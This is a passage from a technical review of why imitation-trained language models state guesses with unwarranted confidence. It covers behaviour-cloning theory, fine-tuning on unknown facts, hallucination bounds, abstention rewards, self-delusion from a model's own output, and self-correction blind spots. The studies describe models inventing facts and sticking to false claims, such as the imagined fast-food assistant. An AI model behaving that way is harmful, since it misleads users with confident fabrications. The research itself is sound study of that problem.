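The demonstrator never entered the code, so no number of recordings would contain an example of the safe option. DAgger, which collects the demonstrator's choices in situations the clone has reached, would not help either, because this demonstrator would always choose the door with the prize. Weihs and colleagues also noted that a clone that goes on to learn from rewards is worse off than a beginner, because it has to unlearn the habit of opening free doors and then find the code by chance. With a six-digit code, a random attempt would succeed one time in a million.

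The written equivalent of the safe option is a phrase such as "I haven't checked". Authors who have checked don't write it.

### Averaging over what the clone cannot see

Weihs and colleagues proved a general result behind the example. Many full situations can look the same to the clone, and it has to give the same probabilities in all of them. The log loss is then lowest when those probabilities are the average of the demonstrator's, weighted by how often each full situation occurs among those that look alike. For text, this is the average over the author's unwritten information *u*, given the text so far *c*:

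o(w | c) = Σ P(u | c) o(w | c, u).

The proof assumes that the clone is flexible enough to represent this average and that training reaches the minimum.

The average of several good policies can be a very poor one. In another of their examples, a learner starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, and can see only a short distance. Suppose each end is 20 steps away and the learner can see one step ahead. A sensible learner walks in one direction until it sees the end, and turns back if the goal isn't there, which takes 39 steps on average. The demonstrator knows where the goal is and takes 20. If the training data at each position are split evenly between the two goal locations, the clone steps left or right with equal probability until it sees an end. This takes 19² = 361 steps on average, and the remaining distance to the goal averages 20, so the total is 381.

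In a two-dimensional version of this task, learners did better when they copied demonstrators whose view was closest to their own, so the demonstrator with the most information isn't necessarily the best one to learn from.

Weihs and colleagues proposed a remedy called ADVISOR, in which a second network tries to reproduce the demonstrator's action from what the learner can see. Where this network succeeds with high confidence, the learner copies the demonstrator, and elsewhere it learns mainly from rewards. Across thirteen tasks, ADVISOR did better than imitation alone, rewards alone, or the two combined in sequence or in parallel. The approach is harder to apply to writing, where an author's next word may be unpredictable because the author knew something the model does not, or because several words would have done equally well.

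### When imitation can match the demonstrator

A learner can sometimes match a demonstrator's results without seeing everything the demonstrator saw. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when this is possible. Their example uses drone film of motorway traffic, which shows the cars' speeds and positions but not the tail lights of the car in front, which the driver behind also used.

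In a simplified version, every quantity is 0 or 1. The visible traffic Z is a coin toss. The tail light L matches Z or differs from it, depending on a second coin toss that the film doesn't show. The driver accelerates exactly when L and Z match. The outcome is good exactly when the action follows this rule, so the driver always gets a good outcome. On film, drivers accelerate half the time whatever the traffic, so the clone does too, and its outcome is good half the time. No other policy based on the film alone would do better.

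Zhang and colleagues first confirmed that cloning achieves the demonstrator's results in the simple case, where the learner sees everything the demonstrator's action depended on and no hidden factor influences both the action and other parts of the situation. This gives a precise reason for the information part of the symmetry assumption.

For the case where the two see different things, they gave a test based on a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects:

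1. Remove the arrows that lead out of the demonstrator's action.
2. Look for a set of facts, all visible to the learner, that makes the action and the outcome independent of each other.
3. If such a set exists, a clone that uses only those facts matches the demonstrator. If none exists, the diagram cannot guarantee a match.

Any connection that remains after the first step comes from causes that the action and the outcome share. The second step accounts for the visible causes, such as the traffic. If no set of visible facts removes the whole connection, the rest comes from a confounder, a hidden cause of both the action and the outcome. The tail light is a confounder because it affects the driver's choice and also determines which choice is right. If it affected only the driver's choice, a clone trained on the film would do as well as the driver.

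The same test separates harmless from harmful hidden knowledge in writing. A journalist may overuse the word "however" because of a teacher unknown to readers, and a clone can safely copy the habit because it doesn't affect whether the article is true. But a chemist's measurement determines both the digits on the page and whether they are correct. A clone without the measurement can match the chemist when the number only has to look plausible, but not when it has to be true.

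The test uses only the diagram of which things affect which. Zhang and colleagues showed that the actual probabilities can sometimes make imitation possible when the diagram alone does not. The test also sets a high standard, because it requires the learner to equal the demonstrator. In the game with the doors, nobody without the demonstrator's information can average 2, but they can still choose a good option that yields 1.

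### A robot that copies only the failures

Demonstrators can also have abilities that the learner lacks. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described this problem in *Against mimicry*, a post on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. The post is probably from September 2015, since the blog lists it next to a companion post, *Mimicry and Meeting Halfway*, which Taylor (2016) dates to 19 September of that year.

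Christiano considered a proposal for safe AI in which a system predicts what its user would do and does that. The proposal is attractive because the system should never do anything the user wouldn't do. He then imagined a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 percent of the time, in about three seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5 percent. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does.

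By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. Log loss is one of these measures if fast stacking is so far beyond the robot that its probability stays close to zero. The remaining probability is then split between stacking slowly and failing. Because the person never stacks slowly, the loss is lowest when nearly all of that probability goes to failing. But the person would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly.

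Christiano also raised the objection that people have information their AI system lacks. He did not think it serious, because the system could still predict the person's behaviour from its own sensor readings. He was right about prediction, but the doors example shows that acting on such a prediction can be much worse than acting sensibly on the same readings.

### Guessing a fact and then relying on it

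Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, applied the argument to language models. A procedure can produce each token with the same probability as the average does by drawing a value for the hidden information *u* from the values that are plausible given the text, and then writing the next token as an author with that information would. The clone's output is therefore the same as if it had guessed the missing fact and then treated the guess as an observation, though the network need not carry out these steps internally. Once a guess is in the text, a model may also treat it as evidence for what comes next, a separate problem that researchers have studied since 2021.

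"Miscalibrated" here refers to the confidence expressed in the model's text, not to its token probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time, and a perfect clone is calibrated in this sense about which token comes next. But a reader sees only the sentence the model produced, which has the confidence of an author who knew the answer, even if the model had spread its probability over hundreds of possible answers.

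Gao was especially concerned about models that fail to ask questions. A person with better common sense than the model has less need to ask for clarification, and a model trained to imitate that person asks just as rarely. Developers could in theory prevent this by putting everything the person knew into the model's context, but so much goes unstated that they would miss something, and nothing in the output would reveal the omission.

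A model can also have more knowledge than its demonstrator. It will then request information it doesn't need and make a decision no better than the demonstrator's. Gao considered this mismatch less dangerous, though it wastes resources and could lead developers to underestimate the model.

The problem can also arise when the clone has exactly the same information as the person it copies. In Gao's example, the person can either work out a sum mentally or accept a small penalty for using a calculator. A clone that is worse at mental arithmetic will use the calculator too rarely, because it copies the habits of someone who needed it less.

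### Birthdays and "I don't know"

Suppose that when a text asks for someone's birthday, the author gives the correct date 98 percent of the time and writes "I don't know" the other 2 percent. A model has learned this pattern but no one's birthday. If birthdays fall evenly over 365 days, its best prediction is 2 percent for "I don't know" and about 0.27 percent (98/365) for each date.

On 10,000 such questions, the model abstains 200 times and gives 9,800 dates, of which about 27 are right. Its log loss is 8.48 bits per answer. A model that abstained 98 percent of the time and spread the other 2 percent of its probability evenly over the dates would have a log loss of 13.87 bits. Next-token prediction therefore penalises the more honest model by 5.39 bits per answer, even though neither model has any information about the birthdays.

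Lowering the temperature doesn't fix this, because a model chooses one token at a time. If dates begin with the month, a month of 31 days has a probability of 0.98 × 31/365, or about 8.3 percent, compared with 2 percent for beginning "I don't know". At a temperature near zero, the model therefore picks a month and then has to complete the date. If it chose among complete answers instead, it would always abstain, because "I don't know" is more likely than any single date.

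The next table shows how the expected results for 1,000 questions change with the number of birthdays the authors and the model know. The calculation assumes that whether an author knows a birthday is independent of whether the model does.

| Authors know | Model knows | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | none | 20 | 3 | 977 |
| 98% | half | 20 | 491 | 489 |
| 98% | all | 20 | 980 | 0 |
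| 40% | none | 600 | 1 | 399 |
| 40% | all | 600 | 400 | 0 |

The number of abstentions depends only on what the authors know. The last row is Gao's reverse case, in which a model that could answer every question answers only 400. A model can know more than the authors it copies because it has also trained on other authors' texts.

Assuming no connection between what authors know and what the model knows is too pessimistic in some settings. Both forum users and models tend to know less about obscure people than about famous ones, so a clone of forum users would abstain more often where it doesn't know the answer. An encyclopaedia helps less, because its authors have usually looked up the birthdays of the obscure people they write about.

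### Fine-tuning on human answers

In a 2023 lecture, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related argument about fine-tuning a base model on human-written answers. The writers don't know what the model knows. If an answer contains a fact that is new to the model, the training example rewards the model for stating something it had no basis for. If a cautious writer answers "I don't know" to a question the model can answer, the example teaches it to withhold what it knows. The right training answer depends on what the model knows, so the same set of human answers can't be right for every model.

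Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested a conjecture that they credit to both Schulman and Gao. To find out which facts Google's PaLM 2-S base model already had, they gave it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They classed a fact as unknown if the correct answer never appeared, which was true of 36 percent of their dataset. They divided the rest into three grades by how reliably the model gave the correct answer.

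They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate questions was highest after 5 to 10 passes through the data. When they stopped training at that point, the model had not yet learned most of the unknown facts, and these did almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned all of them, and its accuracy on test questions had fallen.

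A linear formula fitted the results closely:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of known examples learned) − 8.3 × (share of unknown examples learned),

where both shares are fractions of the whole training set. In a set divided equally between known and unknown facts, learning all the known ones would add 3.65 points and learning all the unknown ones would take away 4.15.

The damage was largest when every training fact was unknown. On test questions that the original model had answered reliably, accuracy was 95.6 percent if training stopped early and 55.8 percent after 50 passes. Removing the unknown examples largely prevented the decline. Training on facts that the model sometimes got right was more useful than training only on those it knew most reliably, because it improved the model's answers to other questions of the same kind.

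These results support the practical warning more strongly than the explanation. Schulman's argument implies that a model will invent answers where it has no knowledge, but Gekhman and colleagues mainly measured the loss of correct answers the model could already give.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on smaller open models and compared possible causes. Their main setting used 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts kept out of the training set rose to 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. This accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

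Kaplan and colleagues found that the damage from fine-tuning depends on the form of the new facts. They used invented facts, some about things with realistic names, such as a fictional city called Bergadena, and others about random identifiers. The facts with realistic names made the model forget real ones, and more of them caused more forgetting. A million facts about random identifiers caused almost no forgetting. This difference would be surprising if fine-tuning caused the damage by teaching a general habit of answering without knowledge. They concluded that a main cause is interference, in which a new fact disturbs stored facts whose internal representations overlap with it.

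This is evidence against imitation as the explanation for forgetting, but much of Schulman's argument is unaffected. Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning, so an invented birthday for a person the model had never encountered would not count. Even if interference makes a fine-tuned model lose facts, imitation explains why it answers instead of abstaining when it lacks them.

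Their remedy reduces the forgetting but does not train the model to write "I don't know". They trained a model for one pass on known facts, kept a frozen copy of it, and then trained on all the facts with an added penalty for moving away from the copy's probabilities. This technique, called self-distillation, reduced the drop in accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. With 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies, accuracy fell 1.7 points from its peak instead of 7.4.

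### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound on how often a base model, before any fine-tuning, should be expected to make false statements about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The bound depends on the singleton rate, which is the share of statements about such facts in the training data whose fact appears exactly once.

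The idea comes from a method of estimation by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If we remove one statement at random from a large collection of statements about birthdays, the person it describes will be missing from the rest exactly when it was the only statement about them. The probability of this is the singleton rate. The probability that the next statement an author writes will be about a person missing from the collection is therefore about the same.

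If 20 percent of the statements are singletons, about one in five new questions of the same kind will concern someone whose birthday the model has never seen. A model that answers all of those questions will get 364 in 365 of them wrong, so its error rate on the whole set will be at least 19.9 percent. The full theorem lowers this bound slightly to account for the limited sample size and any miscalibration of the model's probabilities.

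The allowance for miscalibration matters because a model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would be a bad predictor of authors who usually give a date. The bound therefore applies only to models that imitate their authors well. It doesn't cover facts that a model could work out from other facts. It also assumes that the questions resemble the training texts, so users who ask mostly about famous people would see fewer errors.

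### Doubt about wording and doubt about the world

A model that could tell when it lacked a fact could abstain at the right times. Its token probabilities don't directly show when it lacks one, because they combine two kinds of uncertainty. The model may know that a birthday is 3 March but be unsure whether the author will write "3 March", "March 3" or "the third of March", or it may not know the date. In both cases the probability is spread over several tokens. Statisticians call uncertainty that more knowledge could remove epistemic, and uncertainty that would remain anyway aleatoric.

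Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried to separate uncertainty due to a model's lack of knowledge from uncertainty inherent in the text. They looked for tokens where a small model was uncertain and checked whether a much larger model was confident. If it was, the small model probably lacked knowledge. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read the small model's internal activity, to predict the larger model's confidence. The probes were accurate, and probes trained on one kind of text also worked on others.

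Small models therefore contain information about which of their uncertainties a better model could resolve. The larger model is an imperfect standard for the probes, though, because it learned from the same kind of text and also lacks the author's private knowledge. Facts that appear in that text once or never may be missing from both models. If neither model can predict an obscure person's birthday, this method treats the date like a free choice of wording, although the author had one correct date in mind.

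### Rewards for abstaining

Gao expected reinforcement learning to help, since an overconfident system should earn less reward. Whether it helps depends on how answers are scored. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing a random birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores 0. This scoring encourages guessing even more strongly than imitation does.

Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model how confident it needs to be and setting the penalty to match. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

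p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points.

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

In its 2025 announcement of that paper, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1 percent of questions, answered 24 percent correctly and got 75 percent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 percent, answered 22 percent correctly and got 26 percent wrong. The older model would rank first if only correct answers counted. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewarding abstention.

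In a more direct comparison, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025, *TruthRL*) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50 percent. This reduced false answers by more than a quarter compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Such training moves a model away from the authors it copied. Developers often add a safeguard that works against this, a penalty for departing from the model's earlier probabilities, measured by the KL divergence. In the birthday example, raising the abstention rate from 2 to 98 percent produces a divergence of 5.39 bits per question. Gao pointed out that the standard penalty does not distinguish such a correction from other changes, and suggested looking for one that penalizes corrections to confidence lightly and other changes heavily.

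### Supplying the missing context

Retrieval instead gives the model some of the information the author had. A program searches a collection of documents and puts relevant passages into the context before the model answers. If a passage gives the person's birthday, that information is no longer hidden from the model, and a good clone of an author who had read the passage will write the right date.

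The difficulty is incomplete context, which Gao warned about. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated cases where the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer the question from cases where they didn't. Google's Gemma model answered 10.2 percent of questions incorrectly with no passages and 66.1 percent with insufficient passages. Passages on the right subject made it much less likely to abstain, even when they didn't contain the answer.

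## Models that take their own output as evidence, from 2021

Suppose a model has no information about an obscure person's birthday but writes "3 March", because authors usually give a date. A user then asks for the person's star sign. Authors who write "3 March" have nearly always looked it up, so a clone of them answers "Pisces" with almost full confidence. The probability that the person is a Pisces is only about one in twelve, because the model guessed the date.

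Self-delusion is the error of treating one's own output as evidence about a fact one never observed. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explained how it arises and why it persists even in a model that fits its demonstrators exactly. Ortega and Braun had described the problem in 2010, before large language models existed.

### A prize or a frog

Their smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trains on records of many such games. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

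Half the records begin with box 1 and half with box 2, and all of them end with the prize. The model therefore gives each box probability 1/2. Given the box the expert opens, it predicts the prize with probability 1. Both are correct predictions about the expert.

When the model plays, it picks a box at random, because it assigns the boxes equal probability, and then predicts the prize with probability 1, whichever box it picked. The correct probability is 1/2. The random choice is an ordinary imitation gap, because the expert had information that the model lacks. The certainty is an additional error, which better reasoning from the same information would avoid.

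### Conditioning and intervening

Let *u* again stand for the demonstrator's hidden knowledge, here the number of the box with the prize. Let *a* be the box that the player opens and *o* what it contains. Conditioning on an action means keeping only the records that contain it and asking how often each value of *u* occurs among them. By Bayes' rule,

P(u | a, o) = P(u) P(a | u) P(o | u, a) / Σ P(u′) P(a | u′) P(o | u′, a),

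where the sum runs over all possible values u′. Intervening means setting the action from outside, without regard to *u*, and leaving the rest of the process alone. The notation for this is do(a):

P(u | do(a), o) = P(u) P(o | u, a) / Σ P(u′) P(o | u′, a).

The intervention removes the factor P(a | u), the probability that an expert with knowledge *u* would take action *a*. That factor is good evidence about *u* when an expert acted, but the model's own choice is not evidence of where the prize is, because it did not depend on *u*. The factor P(o | u, a) remains in both formulas, so a model can still learn from the results of its actions.

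Before anyone looks inside the box there is no *o*, and the two rules give

P(u = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1,

P(u = 1 | do(a = 1)) = 1/2.

The records alone can't show which rule to use. If a host waited for the expert to choose a box and then slipped the prize into it, the records would look the same, but the choice would determine where the prize is. A model that chose for itself would then be right to expect the prize in its chosen box. To intervene correctly, a model therefore needs to represent what caused what, as well as which things occurred together.

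### A fresh guess at every step

In a longer task, the corrected rule treats all the model's past actions as interventions and all past observations as ordinary evidence. As in Gao's account of cloning, the model can choose its next action by guessing a value of *u* and doing what an expert who knew that value would do, but the guess now comes from the corrected probabilities.

This procedure is Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing under uncertainty. The program uses each guess for one action, then discards it, updates on the result alone and guesses again. If the program instead conditions on its own actions as evidence, each action makes the guess that led to it more likely next time.

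Ortega and colleagues illustrated the difference with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 percent of the time and each of the others 25 percent. The expert knows which is best but plays it only 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. The table shows the results of both formulas for a model that has been playing one machine.

| What has happened | Probability that this machine is best, conditioning | Intervening |
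|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% |
| One play, a win | 82% | 43% |
| One play, a loss | 33% | 8% |
| Five plays, all losses | 89% | 0.1% |

A loss is three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best one, so each loss should divide the odds that the machine is the best by three. But the model also treats its own choice of machine as evidence, which multiplies those odds by six, because the expert plays the best machine six times as often as any other single machine. The odds therefore double with every loss, and a long losing streak on one machine makes the model nearly certain that it has found the best one.

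Ortega and colleagues ran three simulations of 20 plays under each rule. In one of the conditioning runs, the model played the same wrong machine 19 times and won five times. In another, it settled on a different wrong machine, and in the third it found the right one. In all three intervening runs, the model tried several machines before playing mostly the best one.

Trained networks make the same mistake. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues cloned the slot-machine expert with a network that could remember earlier plays. Its choices closely followed the conditioning formula, and it played the best machine much less often than the expert did. Overfitting can't explain this, because every training update used new demonstrations. They found a similar failure in three simulated control tasks, including a spacecraft-landing game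 in which two engine controls might be swapped. But they had deliberately made the results of actions noisy, so that the expert's actions were the better clue to *u*. The experiments therefore show that the error can be large, but not how common it is.

### Asking what the expert would have done

Ortega and colleagues also gave a way to train the corrected rule. Suppose a player must point to a box twice before anyone opens one. The expert always points to the same box both times, so a clone points at random and then repeats its choice with certainty.

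To correct this, the developers let the model make the first choice itself. An expert who knows where the prize is then names the right box for the second choice. The training loss depends on the probability the model gave to that answer. In games where the model first pointed to box 1, the expert names each box half the time, because the model's choice was unrelated to where the prize was, so the loss is lowest when the model gives each box a probability of 1/2.

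In counterfactual teaching, the training signal is the action the expert would have taken in the model's place. The expert's answer must not enter the model's context, because it would reveal *u*. For observations, the model is trained by factual teaching, which is ordinary prediction of what happened.

DAgger collects the same kind of answer to prepare a clone for unfamiliar situations, and its advantage shrinks as the clone's predictions of the expert become exact. Self-delusion doesn't shrink as those predictions improve. In the slot-machine game, the noisy expert can produce any sequence of plays and wins, so the clone never meets a context that couldn't occur in training. It still draws the wrong conclusion from its own plays, and more demonstrations would only bring it closer to the conditioning formula.

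Replacing the expert with recordings is difficult because once the model's choice differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's choice doesn't help, because that expert may have known a different *u*. Ortega and colleagues regarded training from recordings alone as an open problem. Vuorio and colleagues proved that it is possible if each recording is infinitely long, keeps *u* fixed, and covers every combination of state and action infinitely often. No collection of human writing comes close to meeting those conditions. Vuorio and colleagues' practical method instead lets the learner explore to learn which results go with which values of *u*. It matched DAgger in two of the three control tasks and came close in the third.

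### When the error does harm

A perfect clone that writes alone produces whole texts in the same proportions as its authors. In the game with two boxes, half of its texts would say that the player opened box 1 and found the prize, and the other half that the player opened box 2 and found it. These are exactly the expert's records, and they contain no mistake as text.

Conditioning on one's own words keeps such a text consistent. If a novel's second chapter says that the gardener has a limp, the third chapter should treat the limp as a fact. The author's sentence makes the limp true within the story, so fiction resembles the game in which the host places the prize after the choice.

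The harm begins when part of the text has to agree with something the model didn't write. The model may invent a birthday for a real person, assume a user has a certain kind of computer, or put a guessed file name into a command. The next words then come from a reference book, the user or an error message, and depend on the actual value of *u*. In an example from Vuorio and colleagues, a driver slows down after hearing a forecast of ice. A clone that hasn't heard the forecast could take its own high speed as a sign that the road is clear.

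The harm depends on where the evidence about *u* comes from. If the context already reveals *u*, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. A clear error message can also outweigh the model's earlier guess. The delusion is largest when the expert's actions depend strongly on *u* and their results reveal little about it.

Ortega and colleagues applied the rule to text one token at a time, so that only the user's tokens, not the model's own, count as evidence about *u*. Their paper opens with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant claims that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it twice, and each time it agrees that the menu has tacos, then goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. They also warned that if generated text enters a web corpus, training on that corpus will confirm the model's earlier inventions.

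*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026), a study of generated text in training data, gives some support for the idea that fluent inventions mislead a predictor. The researchers replaced stretches of human text with generated text and measured how well a model predicted the first human token afterwards. The generated text disturbed that prediction more than random tokens did. This is likely because random tokens look uninformative, while generated text resembles an author's words and so shifts the prediction, even though the human continuation was not written to agree with it.

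### The voice of an expert

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied a similar argument to assistants in the post *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*. In the post's example, a Princeton physics professor writes a document in a field unfamiliar to the reader and describes a certain numerical method as the state of the art. A reader who has never heard of the method can still conclude that it probably is, and that the professor won't write a few paragraphs later that Wikipedia contradicts the claim.

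Training rewards a model for treating the preceding text as evidence, because human-written texts contain facts that the model hasn't learned and that help it predict what follows. When the model generates text itself, any claim it hasn't learned is invented, but the model makes the same inference and gives the claim undeserved weight.

Post-training can make this problem worse, according to nostalgebraist. Developers want accurate answers, so they train the model to write like an ideal expert on whatever the user asks about. An expert's statement is stronger evidence than a random author's, so the better the model imitates the expert's manner, the more its continuation should treat its earlier statements as reliable. That would explain why assistants often sound certain and rarely retract what they have written.

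According to the post, generated text can sometimes be informative. A model may write out a fact it would otherwise have failed to use later, or work through a calculation it could not have done in one step. The aim would therefore be to discount only the model's guesses about the world and keep results that follow from information it already has.

One commenter asked whether there was a simpler explanation, that good published writing rarely corrects itself. A model that imitates such writing would then rarely correct itself either, without inferring anything about who is reliable. Both explanations predict the same reluctance to self-correct, so observing it isn't enough to tell which is right.

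Another commenter pointed to o1, an OpenAI model trained to write out long reasoning before answering. In a published mathematics example, o1 began a sentence that needed a fact it hadn't yet worked out. It broke off, went back and derived the fact, instead of just supplying one as a confidently written document would. This is a single example, but it shows that the reluctance is not an unavoidable result of producing text one token at a time.

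### Recognising one's own text

A model can intervene on its own tokens and condition on everyone else's only if it can tell them apart. Ortega and colleagues noted that an ordinary sequence model treats all symbols alike, and suggested thinking of a token and its self-generated version as different symbols. Chat formats partly make this distinction by marking each turn as the user's or the assistant's.

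G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that post-trained models also react to the text itself. They measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is low when the model concentrates on a few options. Their headline figure is that entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. For Llama 3.1 70B, the median was 0.02 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages.

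Web pages differ from chat replies in many ways, so a more informative comparison used different models' replies to the same 20 prompts, all placed in the assistant's turn. Each of the five models had its lowest entropy on its own replies, so the result can't be explained by one model writing more predictable text. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with around 70 billion parameters and close to zero for those with around 2 billion. The base version of Llama did not have lower entropy on the post-trained version's replies than on other models' replies.

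G. and Lindsey then followed the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 through its published stages of training.

| Stage | Entropy on its own text compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference |
| Fine-tuning on example replies | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher elsewhere |
| Training on preferred and rejected replies | Lower in every format |
| Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check | Lower in every format, with a wider gap |

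The effect appeared before the model had trained on any of its own output, which G. and Lindsey found surprising. One explanation they offer is a feedback loop in which post-training makes the assistant's replies more predictable to the model, so its own text contains few surprising tokens, and low surprise in the input leads to low entropy in the output. If so, "recognition" may be little more than an absence of surprise. When they shifted the model's internal representation of surprise upwards, the entropy of its output rose.

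Models can also report explicitly that some words are not theirs. Developers can write the beginning of a model's reply, which is called prefilling. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude models typically say that an out-of-place prefilled response was unintentional. G. and Lindsey asked Llama whether someone had prefilled its answer, after prompts such as a request to choose a food. They could stop it from reporting the prefill by altering its stored representation of the prompt to match the prefilled topic. The change worked without using the model's representation of surprise, so the explicit report seems to depend on a different mechanism from the drop in entropy.

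Neither ability is the same as discounting one's own output as evidence. In the game with two boxes, a model that conditions on its own choice has zero entropy about the contents, while a model that intervenes has one bit. Low entropy after the model's own action is therefore a symptom of the delusion in that game. In ordinary prose it may be harmless, since much of the uncertainty is about wording and topics that the model will choose. G. and Lindsey measured entropy over next tokens, which combines this uncertainty with uncertainty about facts, and did not test whether the models gave their own claims less weight as evidence.

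### Seeing an earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, came closer to such a test. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked for a final answer. In the second request, they either showed the model its original answer or replaced it with "xx". They also gave the model either advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, or no useful advice.

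The original answer was a draw from the model's own probabilities, so it adds no information about the city. A model that correctly treated the answer as its own intervention would be equally confident whether the answer was visible or hidden. But showing Gemma the answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When there was no useful advice and the answer was hidden, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated, but with the answer visible, it was overconfident by 0.21 on average.

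The researchers also changed the source of the answer and the information available. The percentages show how often the final answer differed from the first.

| Version of the test | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities, the model's own answer | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Invented cities with latitudes listed in the prompt, own answer | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Real cities, answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

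Crediting the answer to another model removed the effect. This is roughly the reverse of what the corrected rule requires, because only another model's answer could be independent evidence. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a visible answer serves as a proxy for the evidence that produced it. In the notation of the two boxes, that would mean keeping the factor P(a | u).

In a further test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5 percent of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8 percent of its actual answers. This rules out simple copying and fits the theory, in which a model's own output does not mislead it once the context reveals the truth.

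Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence by the probability that the model would write the same option again. People in conversation tend to repeat their answers, and a model could imitate that habit without changing any of its other predictions about the city. Asking which of two cities lies further north would help to test this alternative explanation, since the model would have to use its earlier answer instead of repeating it. The effect also appeared in GPT-4o and o1-preview, but all these models had undergone post-training, so the experiment doesn't show whether next-token prediction alone produces it.

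*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* tested 19 models and found that they may favour their own earlier choices when judging options. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, used a test in which models could decline to answer, and concluded that the confidence they report reflects their commitment to an answer more than whether it is right.

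Models adjust how much weight they give outside claims. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), they followed a source's answer more often when the prompt gave the source a better accuracy record. The adjustment is imperfect. When hidden-answer trials included opposing advice, Gemma lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify. Still, these models can treat the same statement differently depending on its source, as discounting would require.

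### Errors in the model's own turn

If assistants treat their own statements as coming from a reliable author, they should correct a mistake less often when it appears in their own turn than in the user's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted identical errors in both places and calculated

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy after the error in the user's turn).

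The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 models without reasoning training. These models usually had the knowledge to correct the error, because they corrected it when it came from the user. Reasoning models had small or sometimes negative blind spots, which is much broader evidence for the reply about o1.

Tsui traced the difference to post-training data. In the ordinary instruction datasets he examined, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction, while in one collection of reasoning examples the median was 170. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. This favours the simpler explanation, that models rarely correct themselves because the writing they imitate contains few corrections, though the author's apparent authority may also play a part.

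Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent without any training. Authors tend to write that word when they have noticed a problem, so a model that conditions on it should become more likely to predict a correction. The remedy may therefore work through the same kind of inference as the delusion, with the model treating an inserted word as evidence about the author.

The test is an imperfect measure of discounting. Tsui wrote the errors into the model's turn, so they were not the model's own text, and putting an error in the user's turn also gives the model a new turn in which to reply. He therefore limits his claims to conversational role. When a user's turn contained errors that the models had themselves made and left uncorrected, the models caught 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. They could have corrected at least that share, and the rest may reflect missing knowledge.

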